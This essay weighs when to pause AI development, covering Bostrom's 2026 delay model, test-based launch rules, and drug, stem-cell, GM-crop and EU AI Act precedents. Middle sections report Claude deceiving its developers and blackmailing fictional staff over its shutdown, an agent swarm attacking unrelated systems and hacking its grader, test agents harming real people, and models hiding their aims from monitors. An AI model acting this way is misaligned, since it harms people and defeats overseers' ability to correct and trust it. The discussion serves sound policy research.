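The longest delays are worthwhile when research lowers the risk at a moderate rate. If research lowers the risk by 2 per cent a year, waiting a year takes only 0.4 percentage points off a 20 per cent risk, which is less than the roughly 2.5 per cent of people who die in that year. If research halves the risk each year, the first year takes off 10 points and the second another 5, so it is worth waiting for both. If research lowers the risk by 90 per cent a year, the first year takes off 18 points, leaving little reason to wait much longer.

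If the starting risk is 20 per cent, the formula gives a delay of at most about 3.3 years, no matter how quickly or slowly the risk falls. When the risk falls slowly, small differences in the rate change the delay a lot. The formula gives no delay if the risk falls by less than about 9 per cent a year, but a delay of two years if it falls by 12.5 per cent a year.

The best delay also depends on how people value their future years. For a 20 per cent risk that falls by 10 per cent a year, it rises from 0.7 years to 2.6 if people discount the future by 3 per cent a year, because the distant centuries they might gain then count for less against the danger of dying soon. If life after superintelligence is also twice as good as life now, the best delay falls to zero. It rises to 1.1 years if each extra year of a long life is also worth less than the one before.

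### Before and after a capable system exists

In his basic model, Bostrom assumes that a year of research is equally productive whenever it happens. He drops this assumption in a second version, which divides time at the point when people could first deploy a fully capable system. Before then, researchers have only theory and weaker models, and they do not know which design will matter. Afterwards, they can run the real system under controlled conditions, look for ways it fails and use its abilities to speed up their work. He expects a burst of progress that fades as researchers solve the easiest problems.

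In one of Bostrom's eight scenarios, the capable system is five years away, and until then research lowers the risk by 5 per cent a year. Once the system exists, the risk falls at a rate of 70 per cent a year for 3.6 months, then 25 per cent for a year, 5 per cent for five years and 2 per cent from then on. The risk drops by almost half in the first 16 months after the system arrives, which would take more than 12 years at the earlier rate of 5 per cent.

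The best plan in this scenario is to pause once the system exists, for about nine months if today's risk is 20 per cent, 1.3 years if it is 50 per cent, and 2.2 years if it is 80 per cent. If people can also choose how quickly to develop the system, then at a risk of 20 or 50 per cent they do best to skip the five years and pause for 1.3 years, which means launching 3.7 years before the system would otherwise have existed. Bostrom's motto for this is "swift to harbor, slow to berth". An early rule that slows development does badly here because it prolongs the years in which people die and research achieves little.

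All of this depends on the schedule, which Bostrom presents as plausible but does not derive from data. His eight scenarios and seven starting risks produce 56 cases. A pause is worthwhile in 44 of them, and 32 of those pauses end exactly when one of his assumed rates is replaced by a slower one. So the length of the recommended pause depends largely on his guess about how long the productive period will last.

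Without the burst, the model still does not support early rules. If the risk fell by 5 per cent a year throughout, under the basic formula people would launch as soon as the risk was below 32 per cent, so someone who put it at 20 per cent would not pause at any stage. To justify early restraint within this framework, a person has to believe that the risk is higher or that research on today's models already lowers it quickly, or else count more than the lives of people now living.

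### Launching on evidence

Bostrom's third version drops the assumption that the planner knows how dangerous the system is. The danger could start at any of seven equally likely levels, from 1 to 99 per cent. Once the system exists, researchers run a test every time safety work has cut the danger by another fifth, and the results help them estimate how dangerous the system is. The best plan is therefore a policy that specifies whether to launch or keep working after each possible run of results, rather than a single launch date.

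Tests can lengthen or shorten a pause. In the scenario where the system is five years away, they raise the average pause from 1.3 years to 3.2 and lower the average risk at launch from 20.2 per cent to 17.3. In a scenario where the system already exists, they cut the average pause from 6.3 years to 4.2 and raise the average risk slightly, from 15.4 per cent to 16.9, because people no longer wait years to launch systems that keep passing. The overall benefit is small, at most 3.6 per cent in the model's measure of welfare. Bostrom attributes this partly to his assumption that the tests are infrequent and not very sensitive.

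In Bostrom's model, a moratorium with a fixed end date holds back a safe system for too long and lets a dangerous one launch too soon. A rule that makes launch depend on test results avoids both mistakes. A legislature could in principle write such a rule before the system exists and without knowing how dangerous it will be, as long as it knew how far to trust the tests. Bostrom adds that the tests are valuable only if decision-makers are willing and able to act on the results. A law that nobody can amend would fail that condition if it named the wrong test.

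### What the model leaves out

The largest omission is future generations, which Bostrom leaves for later work. As he notes, his 2003 paper on delayed technological development showed that even very long delays can be worthwhile for someone who counts future people, if the delays lower the risk of extinction. In the 2026 model, the harm from waiting is mostly the deaths of 2.5 per cent of people each year, a small number compared with everyone who might ever live. Someone who counts future people may well agree with Katja Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, that stopping dangerous AI soon matters far more than making sure nobody stops it too much.

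Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who counts Bostrom among the biggest influences on his views about AI, criticizes the paper more harshly in *Full speed ahead!*. He objects that the focus on existing people lets Bostrom disown a reckless conclusion as a mere calculation, and he holds Bostrom responsible for choosing which calculation to publish first. He also thinks the model misdescribes what people want. He says most people would reject outright a gamble between living to 1,000 and dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030, even at far lower odds of disaster than the model accepts, and that many also care about people who are not yet born. Above all, he would require consent from a solid majority of the world's population before anyone launched superintelligence, and he finds no mention of consent in the paper.

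Most of these objections concern how much harm waiting does. If Häggström is right, the pauses should be much longer, but the most productive time for research could still be late. His demand for consent is more about timing, since nobody could organise anything like a world vote in a nine-month pause, and preparations would have to begin well before the system existed. His complaint about recklessness is a fair description of the model's results, because in some cases the best choice under the model is to launch at once despite a 95 per cent chance of catastrophe. The complaint is less fair to Bostrom's stated conclusion, since he draws no policy from the model and says that nobody controls the date of superintelligence as if by turning a knob.

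The model also assumes that the system can cause a catastrophe only at launch, so researchers can study the finished system for as long as they like without risking one. Bostrom considers a world that becomes more dangerous around that time, for instance because weaker AI systems have spread the means to make bioweapons. If this doubles the ordinary death rate, the nine-month pause in the five-year scenario shrinks to 3.6 months. But he does not model an accident during the research itself.

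### What capable models have taught researchers

There is good evidence that some dangers become visible only in capable models, and Amodei builds his case for slowing down on this point. When people first proposed a pause in 2023, he thought it made little sense because he could not see what researchers would do with the extra time. Models then could not act coherently in the world and were capable of little deception or hacking. Slowing down to study their alignment (how far an AI system's aims match what people intend) seemed to him like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He now calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight". He believes that if companies had another year or two before models reach critical levels of capability, and spent it on alignment, they could greatly reduce the risk.

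Amodei's essay *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) describes two Anthropic experiments that illustrate Bostrom's point. In one, researchers gave the company's model Claude training data suggesting that Anthropic was evil, and Claude went on to deceive and undermine Anthropic's employees. In the other, Claude blackmailed fictional employees who controlled its shutdown button. Both behaviors require a model to follow a situation and plan several steps ahead, so researchers could hardly have run the same experiments on the chatbots of a few years earlier.

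A third case came from a 2026 accident that Amodei calls the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident. A swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task, without being asked to. By his account, the agents also tried to hack the program that graded them, and some sacrificed themselves for the success of the group. The damage was small, but Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar aims could take over much of the internet.

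Theorists had long predicted deception and resistance to shutdown, but these cases showed how the models companies were building behaved, and gave researchers examples to study. This supports the claim that scaling up a technology is sometimes the only way to learn about it. It also supports Amodei's view that slowing down is worth more now than in 2023, and counts against the view that a pause in 2023 would have taught researchers just as much.

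The evidence fits less well with the stronger assumption that the burst of learning will come only once a fully capable system exists. All three findings came from models well short of superintelligence, and researchers could use them straight away. If researchers can learn something about the next generation of models from each one, the productive period has already begun, and it may be better to slow down now than to hurry towards the final system and pause there. At a starting risk of 20 per cent, the basic formula gives the year or two that Amodei wants if research lowers the risk by only 10.5 to 12.5 per cent a year. Amodei has an interest here as the head of a leading company, and one attraction of his plan is that developers could slow down together without giving up their commercial advantage.

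### Whether the evidence will come in time

Geoffrey Irving expects the most important knowledge about AI to come too late to use. He was chief scientist at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, after working at OpenAI and DeepMind. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, Irving (2026) puts the chance that superintelligence kills everyone at about 50 per cent. He does not claim the figure is precise, and uses it to show how many basic disputes about AI remain open. He does not expect these disputes to be resolved in time to change course, so he wants a pause now.

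In Bostrom's framework, how long to delay a system with a 50 per cent risk depends on how fast research lowers that risk. The basic formula gives a delay of 9.4 years if research lowers it by 10 per cent a year, but no delay if research lowers it by only 2 per cent. Irving need not accept that way of counting, which ignores future generations, but his deeper disagreement is about the order of events. Bostrom's schedule includes a period when the system exists, researchers are learning quickly and people can still decide not to launch it. Irving doubts that the main questions will be settled while people still have that choice. His essay states a judgement, so the case for it has to come from how well people can measure and oversee existing models.

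### Measurement

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures their ability by how long the tasks they can complete would take a skilled person. By early 2026, one model had become too capable for METR's tests to measure precisely. Ajeya Cotra (2026), who works at METR, reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Anthropic's Opus 4.6 could complete tasks of about 12 hours half the time, with a plausible range of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra explained that the test set contained few very long tasks and that METR had often guessed how long those would take a person.

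METR responded with harder tasks, and in November Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research were improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure. Measurement was still possible, but the new results came more than eight months after Cotra's post. In METR's original results, the length of task that models could complete doubled every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). At that pace, it quadruples in eight months. A pause of a few months leaves little time to build a new set of tests.

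The November update also bears on the assumption that a capable system will help make itself safe. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, Newsroom America reported. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. They have improved fastest at work that a computer can check, such as coding and mathematics, which excludes much of safety research. A fully capable system might do far better. If it does not, Bostrom's burst will depend on how fast people can work.

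### Oversight

Developers often use one AI model to monitor another by reading its actions and the reasoning it writes as it works, but this may be getting less reliable. In December, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported that several of the properties that let monitors catch bad behaviour were weakening. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), found that some were weakening faster than AISI had expected when it warned about the problem in May.

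Amodei has said that if anyone had built a system equal to a whole country of geniuses, everyone would know. Häggström objects that a misaligned superintelligence might understand its situation well enough to hide both its aims and its abilities. Irving also worries about concealment and says it is increasingly common in the latest and most capable models, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026).

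A small calculation shows why this matters for a rule that relies on tests. Suppose a system is equally likely to be safe or dangerous, that a safe one always passes, and that a dangerous one fails each test half the time. After five passes, the chance that the system is dangerous falls from 50 per cent to 3 per cent. Now suppose a dangerous system can usually recognise a test and behave well, so that it fails only one time in ten. Five passes then leave the chance of danger at 37 per cent. A regulator who mistakes the second kind of test for the first will approve a system that is more than ten times as likely to be dangerous as the regulator believes.

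In Bostrom's model, each new test depends on progress in safety work, because people learn how to probe a system as they make it safer. AISI's findings suggest the opposite, since models have been getting harder to oversee as they improve. Late study could still succeed, because researchers may find methods that do not depend on what a model writes down. But a legislature cannot safely assume that the tests will work best when the stakes are highest.

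### Access, accidents and short leads

Even if researchers at an AI company come to understand its models, the public may not. Bengio and Stix (2025) warned in *When it Comes to AI, What We Don't Know Can Hurt Us* that much of the most advanced work takes place inside companies and out of public view. The difficulty remains even when a company cooperates. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave outside evaluators unusual access and let them publish their main conclusions, but it redacted most of the evidence they found most informative. The company said it wanted to remove information that could speed up other developers. That is a reasonable concern, but the redactions leave legislators unable to check the grounds for the conclusions. Amodei's proposal to place outside evaluators permanently inside every leading company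 would help with access but would not by itself settle what they may publish.

Studying capable systems is also dangerous. In August 2026 AISI reported that AI agents in one of its hacking tests had taken sustained action against real people, well beyond their task. AISI paused its highest-risk hacking tests while it tightened controls on internet access, set up live monitoring and reconsidered how it designs the tests. By 1 October it could resume most of its testing, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). An interruption of that length would use up much of a 3.6-month burst. The incident is also a reason to work out safe methods on weaker models first.

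Companies may not have time for a late pause. Bostrom finds a pause relatively attractive if the leading developer uses its lead to take extra precautions, because this needs no regulator and ends by itself when a rival catches up. But he says it is unclear who is ahead, and that any lead is only a few months. On the schedule in his five-year scenario, a lead of 3.6 months would give the company time to cut the risk by about 30 per cent. It would miss the following year of fairly fast progress, which would bring the total reduction to almost half.

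AI may make these leads harder to use. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded from METR's report that Anthropic had probably already passed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, which is progress at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to the work. Safety teams could use the same tools, so faster research need not favour capabilities. But officials and legislators will not speed up as much. A pause can outlast one company's lead only if companies agree on it or a government imposes it. If a government waits for the capable system before it seeks the legal power to delay a launch or hires people who can judge the test results, it may spend the most productive months of research preparing to act.

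## Rules that stop the research needed to judge them

A government that waits may be unready when it needs to act, but one that acts early may cut off the research it needs to judge its own rule. In the worst case, the lack of evidence itself keeps the rule in place:

1. A government restricts a substance or method because nobody has shown that it is safe or useful.
2. The restriction makes studies slow, expensive or illegal, so scientists carry out fewer of them.
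3. When someone asks the government to lift the restriction, officials reply that the evidence is missing.

This loop is the strongest form of the claim that early rules lock in ignorance, because the rule can last even if officials review it regularly and in good faith. But any step in the loop can fail. Scientists may find other money or do the work abroad. A restriction that only slows research postpones the answer. If the pace falls by 40 per cent, ten years of work take almost seventeen. The government may also keep the rule after the evidence arrives because its reasons were moral or political, which may be a bad outcome but isn't one caused by ignorance.

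A government can also restrict the use of a technology without restricting research on it. It can forbid pharmacies to sell a drug and still let hospitals test it. Restricting use usually reduces research too, since companies seldom pay to study a product they cannot sell. But a scientist who loses a sponsor can look for another, while one who is refused a required licence has to stop.

### Cannabis and psychedelics

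The US Controlled Substances Act of 1970 sorts drugs into five schedules. Schedule I, the strictest, is for drugs with a high potential for abuse, no accepted medical use in the United States, and no accepted safety under medical supervision. The second and third tests depend on what scientists and doctors have established.

Lack of knowledge was an explicit reason for putting cannabis in Schedule I. In August 1970 Roger Egeberg, a senior federal health official, told Congress that much about the plant was still unknown, and advised keeping it in Schedule I at least until studies then under way had finished. In 1972 a national commission recommended ending criminal penalties for private possession. President Nixon rejected the recommendation, and cannabis stayed in Schedule I.

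Doctors gave psychedelics such as LSD to tens of thousands of patients in the 1950s and 1960s, before a United Nations convention restricted the drugs in 1971. According to *The Use of Psychedelics in the Treatment of Medical Conditions*, a review of registered trials, these patients suffered few adverse events, and the drugs were restricted largely because people associated them with cultural turmoil and opposition to the Vietnam War.

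*Challenges and Barriers in Conducting Cannabis Research* (2017), part of a report by the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, describes what a scientist had to do to run a clinical trial of cannabis. The scientist applied to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines, and waited at least 30 days. The scientist also needed a letter from the National Institute on Drug Abuse describing the cannabis it could provide. The Drug Enforcement Administration required a registration, a site licence and a research protocol with security details, and its local officials might inspect the building. The cannabis had to be kept in a safe, a steel cabinet or a vault. An ethics board had to approve the trial, as for any drug, and some states required their own approvals. Until 2015, studies without federal funding went through a further review, which the government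 dropped because it duplicated the FDA's.

Scientists who had all these approvals still had trouble getting suitable cannabis. From 1968 the University of Mississippi was the only grower that supplied them. Its cannabis was often weaker than what dispensaries sold and might have spent years in a freezer, and federal sources offered few of the oils, edibles and concentrates that people were buying. The National Academies warned that findings from this material might not apply to the products people used. The DEA announced in 2016 that it would register more growers, but it did not begin to end the monopoly until 2021, according to *Neurogenetic and Epigenetic Aspects of Cannabinoids*.

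Federal funding also favoured research on harms. The National Institutes of Health, the main US funder of medical research, spent $111 million on cannabinoids (the active compounds in cannabis and related substances) in 2015. Its drug-abuse institute, which studies addiction, provided 59 per cent of that and spent only about a sixth of its share on possible treatments. The government therefore funded relatively little of the research that might have established a medical use.

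Meanwhile, 25 states had legalised medical cannabis by October 2016, and legal sales that year came to about $7.1 billion. Patients in those states could buy products in a shop that scientists could not get from the only federal supplier. The law was still restricting research after it had largely stopped restricting use there. This suggests that letting people use a technology is not enough for a society to learn about it. Millions of people were using cannabis, but the National Academies still found that patients, doctors and officials lacked the evidence they needed to make sound decisions.

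The amount of research the law prevented is harder to determine. The National Academies concluded that Schedule I status impeded research, and noted reports that the bureaucracy had deterred a number of scientists. They cited a 2013 review by the British psychopharmacologist David Nutt and two colleagues for the latter point, so the two accounts are not fully independent. In Britain at about that time, only three hospitals held a licence for the most restricted drugs, and getting one took about a year and cost thousands of pounds. Heroin was easier to study than cannabis because British doctors could already prescribe it. According to Imperial College London's *drug laws censor science researchers*, Nutt and his co-authors wanted governments to exempt research from the severe restrictions, which would have left the rules on recreational use unchanged.

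Nutt (2015) wrote in *Illegal Drugs Laws* that drug laws had "effectively banned" many drugs from research for over 50 years. That is too strong for cannabis, since one federal funder spent $111 million on cannabis research in a single year, although it spent $473 million on alcohol research. The claim is closer to the truth for psychedelics, where clinical work almost disappeared for decades. But some scholars blame that decline more on the difficulty of proving that the drugs work, because patients can usually tell whether they have taken LSD or a placebo, which undermines the standard placebo-controlled trial. Cannabis and LSD also have no close counterpart that was left uncontrolled, so it is hard to separate the effect of the law from these other causes.

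A company with money and a specific product could overcome the barriers. In 2018 GW Pharmaceuticals, a British firm, won FDA approval for an epilepsy medicine made from cannabidiol, a compound in cannabis. Officials moved the medicine out of Schedule I but left the plant there. Researchers could not easily move their work to another country, because the UN drug conventions commit most governments to similar controls.

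In April 2026 the Justice Department (2026) moved FDA-approved cannabis medicines and products under state medical licences to Schedule III, a much less restrictive category. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, said this would allow research on safety and efficacy. But the department based the order on treaty obligations and the states' long experience of regulating medical cannabis, without waiting for the trials that the old rules had discouraged.

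Other cannabis is still in Schedule I. The DEA began a hearing on wider rescheduling in June, and a DEA judge stayed the process in early October, according to Psychedelics Today's *Weekly Psychedelic Policy Briefing* (2026). The parties filed their final briefs in November, and the judge had not yet ruled, according to Angell's *DEA And Marijuana Rescheduling Opponents File Final Briefs In Hearing* (2026).

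US agencies have taken conflicting positions on psychedelics. In August, a federal health agency acknowledged that Schedule I status had hampered studies for decades and advised states to prepare for the approval of psilocybin and MDMA (Angell, 2026, *States Should Start Planning Now For FDA Approval Of Psychedelics*). A month later, the DEA moved to ban several more psychedelics (Gorsline, 2026, *DEA Moves To Ban Several Psychedelics*). Yet it has also proposed letting manufacturers make more psilocybin in 2026 (Psychedelics Today, 2026, *Psychedelic News Briefing*). Companies have brought these drugs close to approval while they were still in Schedule I, so the restrictions seem to have delayed the necessary research for a very long time rather than blocked it permanently.

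### Embryonic stem cells

The best measurements of such rules' effects come from one that restricted only federal funding. Human embryonic stem cells can develop into any of the body's more than 200 cell types. James Thomson of the University of Wisconsin and his colleagues first isolated them in 1998, using a method that destroyed embryos. In August 2001 President George W. Bush allowed federal funding for research on existing cell lines (cultures that keep renewing themselves), but not for creating or studying new ones. Scientists could still use private or state money for that.

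Bush made this rule because he objected to destroying embryos, not because too little was known about the cells. No discovery about what the cells could do would have answered that objection. The case therefore cannot show the whole loop, but it is a good test of the second step, whether a restriction reduces research.

Furman, Murray and Stern (2012), in *Growing Stem Cells*, counted the US-led and foreign-led papers that cited 16 founding papers on human embryonic stem cells. They did the same for 51 founding papers on RNA interference, a way of switching off genes. The 2001 policy did not apply to RNA interference, but American scientists had pioneered both fields in 1998, and both had spread abroad at a similar rate. If American biology had merely been losing ground to the rest of the world, US-led research would have fallen behind in both fields.

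US stem-cell research was 35 to 40 per cent below the level this control group predicted. The gap was 51 per cent in 2001, 59 per cent in 2002 and 2003, and 29 per cent from 2004 to 2007. By 2007 it was no longer statistically significant. If each year counts equally, American scientists lost nearly three years' worth of this work out of seven.

The fall in 2001 is surprisingly large for a policy that Bush announced in August, since a project usually takes at least six months to reach publication. Furman and colleagues think uncertainty explains part of the fall. After the 2000 election nobody knew what the new president would decide, and his administration put grant applications on hold while it reviewed the question. The prospect of a rule may therefore have discouraged research before the rule existed.

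The policy also looks restrictive mainly compared with what scientists had expected. The Clinton administration had invited applications for federal grants but had not awarded any, so this research first received federal money under Bush's policy. But most of the approved cell lines were contaminated with mouse cells, which made them a poor basis for treatments.

Scientists at rich institutions got round the limits. At the top 25 US universities, the average shortfall was about 33 per cent and almost disappeared after 2003. Elsewhere in the country it was about 46 per cent and only partly closed. Harvard set up a stem cell institute in 2004 and had raised about $50 million from donors by 2006. Scientists who also held federal grants had to keep the privately funded work in separate laboratories. Fred Gage of the Salk Institute told The Scientist, in *Bush and Science at Loggerheads*, that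 he was limiting his effort in the field because of the time and resources it took.

*Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States* (Vakili, McGahan and colleagues, 2015) seems at first to contradict these earlier findings. It counted publications up to 2010 and found no significant overall effect on American research. It also divided other countries into those with flexible policies and those with constrained ones, where the research was typically illegal.

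| Share of publications | Embryonic stem cells | Other stem cells | RNA interference |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 34% | 29% | 34% |
| Countries with flexible policies | 54% | 43% | 37% |
| Countries with constrained policies | 11% | 28% | 25% |

The two studies largely agree once we account for the dates. Scientists published only 42 papers on the cells in the first five years after Thomson's, so most of the papers in a total through 2010 appeared after the American recovery began. Vakili and colleagues also mention an early lag. Both studies show a temporary loss, and the later one shows that little of it was still visible by the end of the decade.

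The bottom row of the table suggests that legal limits on research reduce it much more than limits on public funding do. Countries such as Germany, Japan and Italy produced a quarter or more of the work in the two comparison fields but only 11 per cent of the work on embryonic stem cells. This evidence is weaker than the American comparison, because scientists in those countries may have avoided the field even without the laws if they shared the moral objections behind them.

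Some of the research moved. American scientists worked with partners in flexible countries 3.9 times as often as with partners in constrained ones, compared with 1.5 times in the other two fields. Research also moved within the United States, towards states such as California that funded it themselves. The loss lasted longer in the creation of new cell lines, the work the policy targeted. A 2014 study cited by Vakili and colleagues found that American output in this area had fallen relative to the rest of the field. President Obama lifted the limits in March 2009. He could do so because he had won an election, and the scientific case for the research had changed little.

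### Field trials of genetically modified crops

Since 1990, anyone who wants to grow a genetically modified plant outdoors in the European Union, even on one experimental plot, has needed consent from a national authority. Legislators cited uncertainty about the environmental effects. They intended research to continue in stages, from the greenhouse to a small plot to a commercial field, with evidence from each stage informing the next.

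Most developers stopped taking the second step. They notified authorities of well over 200 trials a year at the peak in the late 1990s. Governments then blocked new commercial approvals from 1998 to 2004, and notifications fell by about three-quarters within a few years. Notifications recovered to roughly 100 a year in the late 2000s, then dropped to around ten by the late 2010s. US officials, by contrast, approved 1,194 field releases in 2002 and about 800 a year over the following decade. These counts are rough because one notification can cover several sites.

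The first fall began before the EU tightened the rules on trials in a 2001 directive, so those rules cannot explain it. When the European Commission's research centre surveyed developers soon afterwards, most of the private companies that replied had cancelled projects, and they blamed the unclear legal situation and consumers' reluctance. In other words, restrictions on use had reduced research by removing the market for its results. Some of the work left Europe. In 2012 the German company BASF moved the headquarters of its plant biotechnology business to North Carolina. Opponents also tore up many trials, which they could find easily because the law requires public registers of the sites. In 2024 vandals destroyed Italy's first field trial of gene-edited rice within weeks of planting.

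Europeans still learned about the general risks. Over 25 years the EU funded more than 130 research projects on genetically modified organisms, and in 2010 the Commission concluded from them that biotechnology is not in itself riskier than conventional plant breeding. European scientists could also read the results from the Americas, where farmers were growing genetically modified crops on a huge scale. But they could not get evidence from abroad about local conditions, such as how a crop affects the weeds and insects in a European field.

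A government can delay commercial use of a technology and still study its effects, as Britain did in the same period. From 1999 companies agreed to delay commercial growing while the government paid scientists to compare genetically modified, herbicide-tolerant crops with ordinary ones on more than 200 fields. The scientists found fewer weeds and fewer of some insects among the modified beet and oilseed rape, and more among the modified maize. Laboratory tests could not have shown these effects, and a ban that covered trials as well as sales would have prevented the study.

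The European case is therefore weak evidence that rules block the research needed to judge them. The restrictions stayed in place as knowledge accumulated, whereas US officials relaxed their guidelines on recombinant DNA as experience grew. In 2015 the EU let member states ban the cultivation of genetically modified crops for reasons other than safety, such as farm policy or land use, which field trials could not resolve.

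In 2018 the EU's highest court ruled that gene-edited plants fall under the rules for genetically modified organisms, even if the edit is a small change that could have arisen naturally. The Commission proposed an exemption in 2023, and negotiators for the Parliament and member states agreed on a version of it in December 2025. Plants that conventional breeding could also have produced would be exempt from most of the rules once an authority had verified that they qualify. The new rules would apply only after a two-year transition, so a scientist who wanted to test such a plant outdoors in 2026 still needed consent under the 2001 directive. England has required only a notification for comparable trials since 2022.

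### AI rules and safety research

The main AI laws now in force mostly do not restrict safety research. California's SB 53 requires disclosures but does not forbid any experiments. The EU's AI Act exempts scientific research, and New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in 2025, did not cover universities doing academic work.

The cannabis case suggests that a legal exemption for research may do little in practice. US law always allowed scientists to study cannabis with the right approvals, but the approval process held up their research, as did the poor match between the cannabis they could get and the cannabis people used. Outside researchers who study AI have a similar problem with access to models. When the Trump administration revoked public access to Anthropic's model Fable in 2026, it also shut out any researcher who relied on that access. They could study weaker models,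 but their findings might not apply to the one that worried the government.

Companies can also block this kind of research without any law. In 2024 the US Copyright Office rejected a request for a legal exemption to protect researchers who bypass technical barriers in order to test AI systems for bias and other harms. It did so partly because the obstacles the researchers described came from companies' control of their own platforms, not from copyright law. A rule requiring companies to grant access would help these researchers more than an exemption.

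Proposals to halt development would restrict safety research more directly, though how much depends on the drafting. Max Tegmark's proposed ban on superintelligence would leave researchers free to study weaker systems. Paul Christiano's proposed pause on algorithmic progress could stop some safety work too, because a better method of training a model to behave well is an algorithmic advance. Researchers sometimes make a model deceptive on purpose to study how deception arises and how to detect it. A law against building deceptive models would forbid these experiments unless it included an exception. Bans on chatbot therapy could likewise rule out the clinical trials that would show whether it helps.

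Under a broad exception, a developer could label almost anything as safety research, and much of the work that makes models safer also makes them more capable. Legislators could instead require a licence for dangerous experiments, but they would need to set deadlines for the officials who grant licences. Li Gan's proposal avoids part of the problem by requiring companies to do only safety research for the first 12 months, although someone would still have to decide what counts.

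If a rule restricts research, it will probably hurt some researchers more than others. This happened with stem cells, where Harvard could replace federal money but many other universities could not. A restriction on releasing models would let a company's own staff keep studying them but stop outsiders from doing so. Outsiders could not easily avoid the restriction by moving abroad, because they would still need access to the models.

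Nobody appears to have measured whether an AI law has reduced safety research. The method Furman and colleagues used requires a rule that surprised scientists, a similar field the rule did not affect, and published papers that reflect the work people actually did. These conditions are hard to meet for AI laws because legislatures debate bills in public for months or years, safety researchers can switch topics quickly, and companies never release much of the research done there. In one recorded interruption, AISI itself decided to suspend its highest-risk hacking tests in 2026, although no law required it to.

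## Rules aimed at the wrong feature

A rule can leave researchers free to work and still do little good because it covers the wrong things. Legislators have to say which products or companies a rule applies to, in terms that an inspector can check. They may name a category, such as software that screens job applicants, or use a proxy, a measurable feature that stands in for the risk, such as the size of a ship or the amount of computation used to train an AI model. Either way, they base the choice on what they know when they draft the rule.

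These choices can become outdated. British rules of 1894 set the number of lifeboats by a ship's tonnage, and the top bracket was 10,000 tons and upwards because few liners were then much bigger. The *Titanic*, at about 46,000 tons in 1912, fell into the same bracket. It carried more lifeboats than the law required, but they had places for only about half the people on board. Officials could have fixed the rule by extending the scale, because tonnage was still a fair guide to how many people a ship carried. A rule is harder to fix when the feature it measures no longer tracks the risk.

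### The AI Act, from uses to models

The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, nineteen months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The proposal sorted AI systems by their intended use. It banned a few uses, such as social scoring by public authorities, and placed strict duties on high-risk ones, including hiring, credit scoring, school admissions and border control. Makers of chatbots and deepfakes only had to tell people they were dealing with AI. The proposal did not regulate most other software.

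Regulating AI by its intended use suited the systems of 2021, when a company typically built each one for a single job. A hiring program that turns down women harms them whatever mathematics it uses. But a general-purpose model has no single intended use. Teichmann's *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* says one such model can be adapted to write code, give medical advice or drive vehicles. Under the Act's 2021 draft, the developer of such a model might have had no duties. A small firm that used the model to sort CVs would have taken on all the duties for high-risk systems, even though it could not inspect the model.

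Governments noticed the gap before ChatGPT appeared. In November 2021 Slovenia, which was chairing the talks among member states, suggested excluding most general-purpose systems from the law. France took the opposite position in 2022, and the European Parliament voted in June 2023 to impose duties on developers of these systems. In December 2023 negotiators agreed on a separate chapter for general-purpose models, with extra duties for those that pose a "systemic risk". The Act came into force in August 2024.

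The first draft missed what turned out to matter most, as critics of early rules would expect. But negotiators spent more than two years correcting it before any of it applied, so the original version never bound anyone. A faster legislature would have enacted the draft without those corrections.

Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, criticize the new chapter because the Act defines systemic risk by "actual or reasonably foreseeable" negative effects. They think this definition largely ignores failures that spread unpredictably from one connected system to another. They expect some of the worst AI accidents to happen this way.

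The list of banned uses also became outdated. The 2021 draft anticipated deepfakes, but it treated the danger as deception, so it required a label. A label does not help a woman whose classmates are sharing a fake nude picture of her. In July 2026 the EU banned AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of people without their consent. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law that added the ban, cites the spread of "nudification" apps since the Act was adopted. The ban has applied since 2 December.

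Its drafters seem to have learned from the earlier list. The ban covers tools made to produce such pictures. It also covers general image generators if the pictures are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the provider lacks adequate safeguards. What counts as adequate depends on the state of the art, so the standard should rise as safeguards improve. The law still lets companies develop the underlying ability to generate images.

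### Why the EU postponed the high-risk duties

The Omnibus also postponed the duties on high-risk systems, which had been the centre of the original proposal. The start date for listed uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, moved from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI built into products with their own safety laws, such as lifts and medical devices, it moved from August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

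The official reason is that the technical standards were late. The Act requires high-risk systems to be accurate and robust, among other things, but it does not say how accurate or how to measure accuracy. It leaves this to standards bodies, and presumes that a company that follows an official standard complies with the law. *AI Act* (2025), a briefing by European Parliament researchers last updated in October 2026, says the Commission requested the standards in May 2023 and wanted them by April 2025. The standards bodies missed that deadline and then a second one in August 2025. The first standard, on how companies manage quality, appeared in October 2026, and the rest are still in development.

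Many governments were also slow to set up the authorities to enforce the rules. The Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Simplifying European AI Regulation*, an independent study, also found that standards were missing and that authorities were set up late. The missing standards were therefore a real obstacle, even if some people found their absence convenient.

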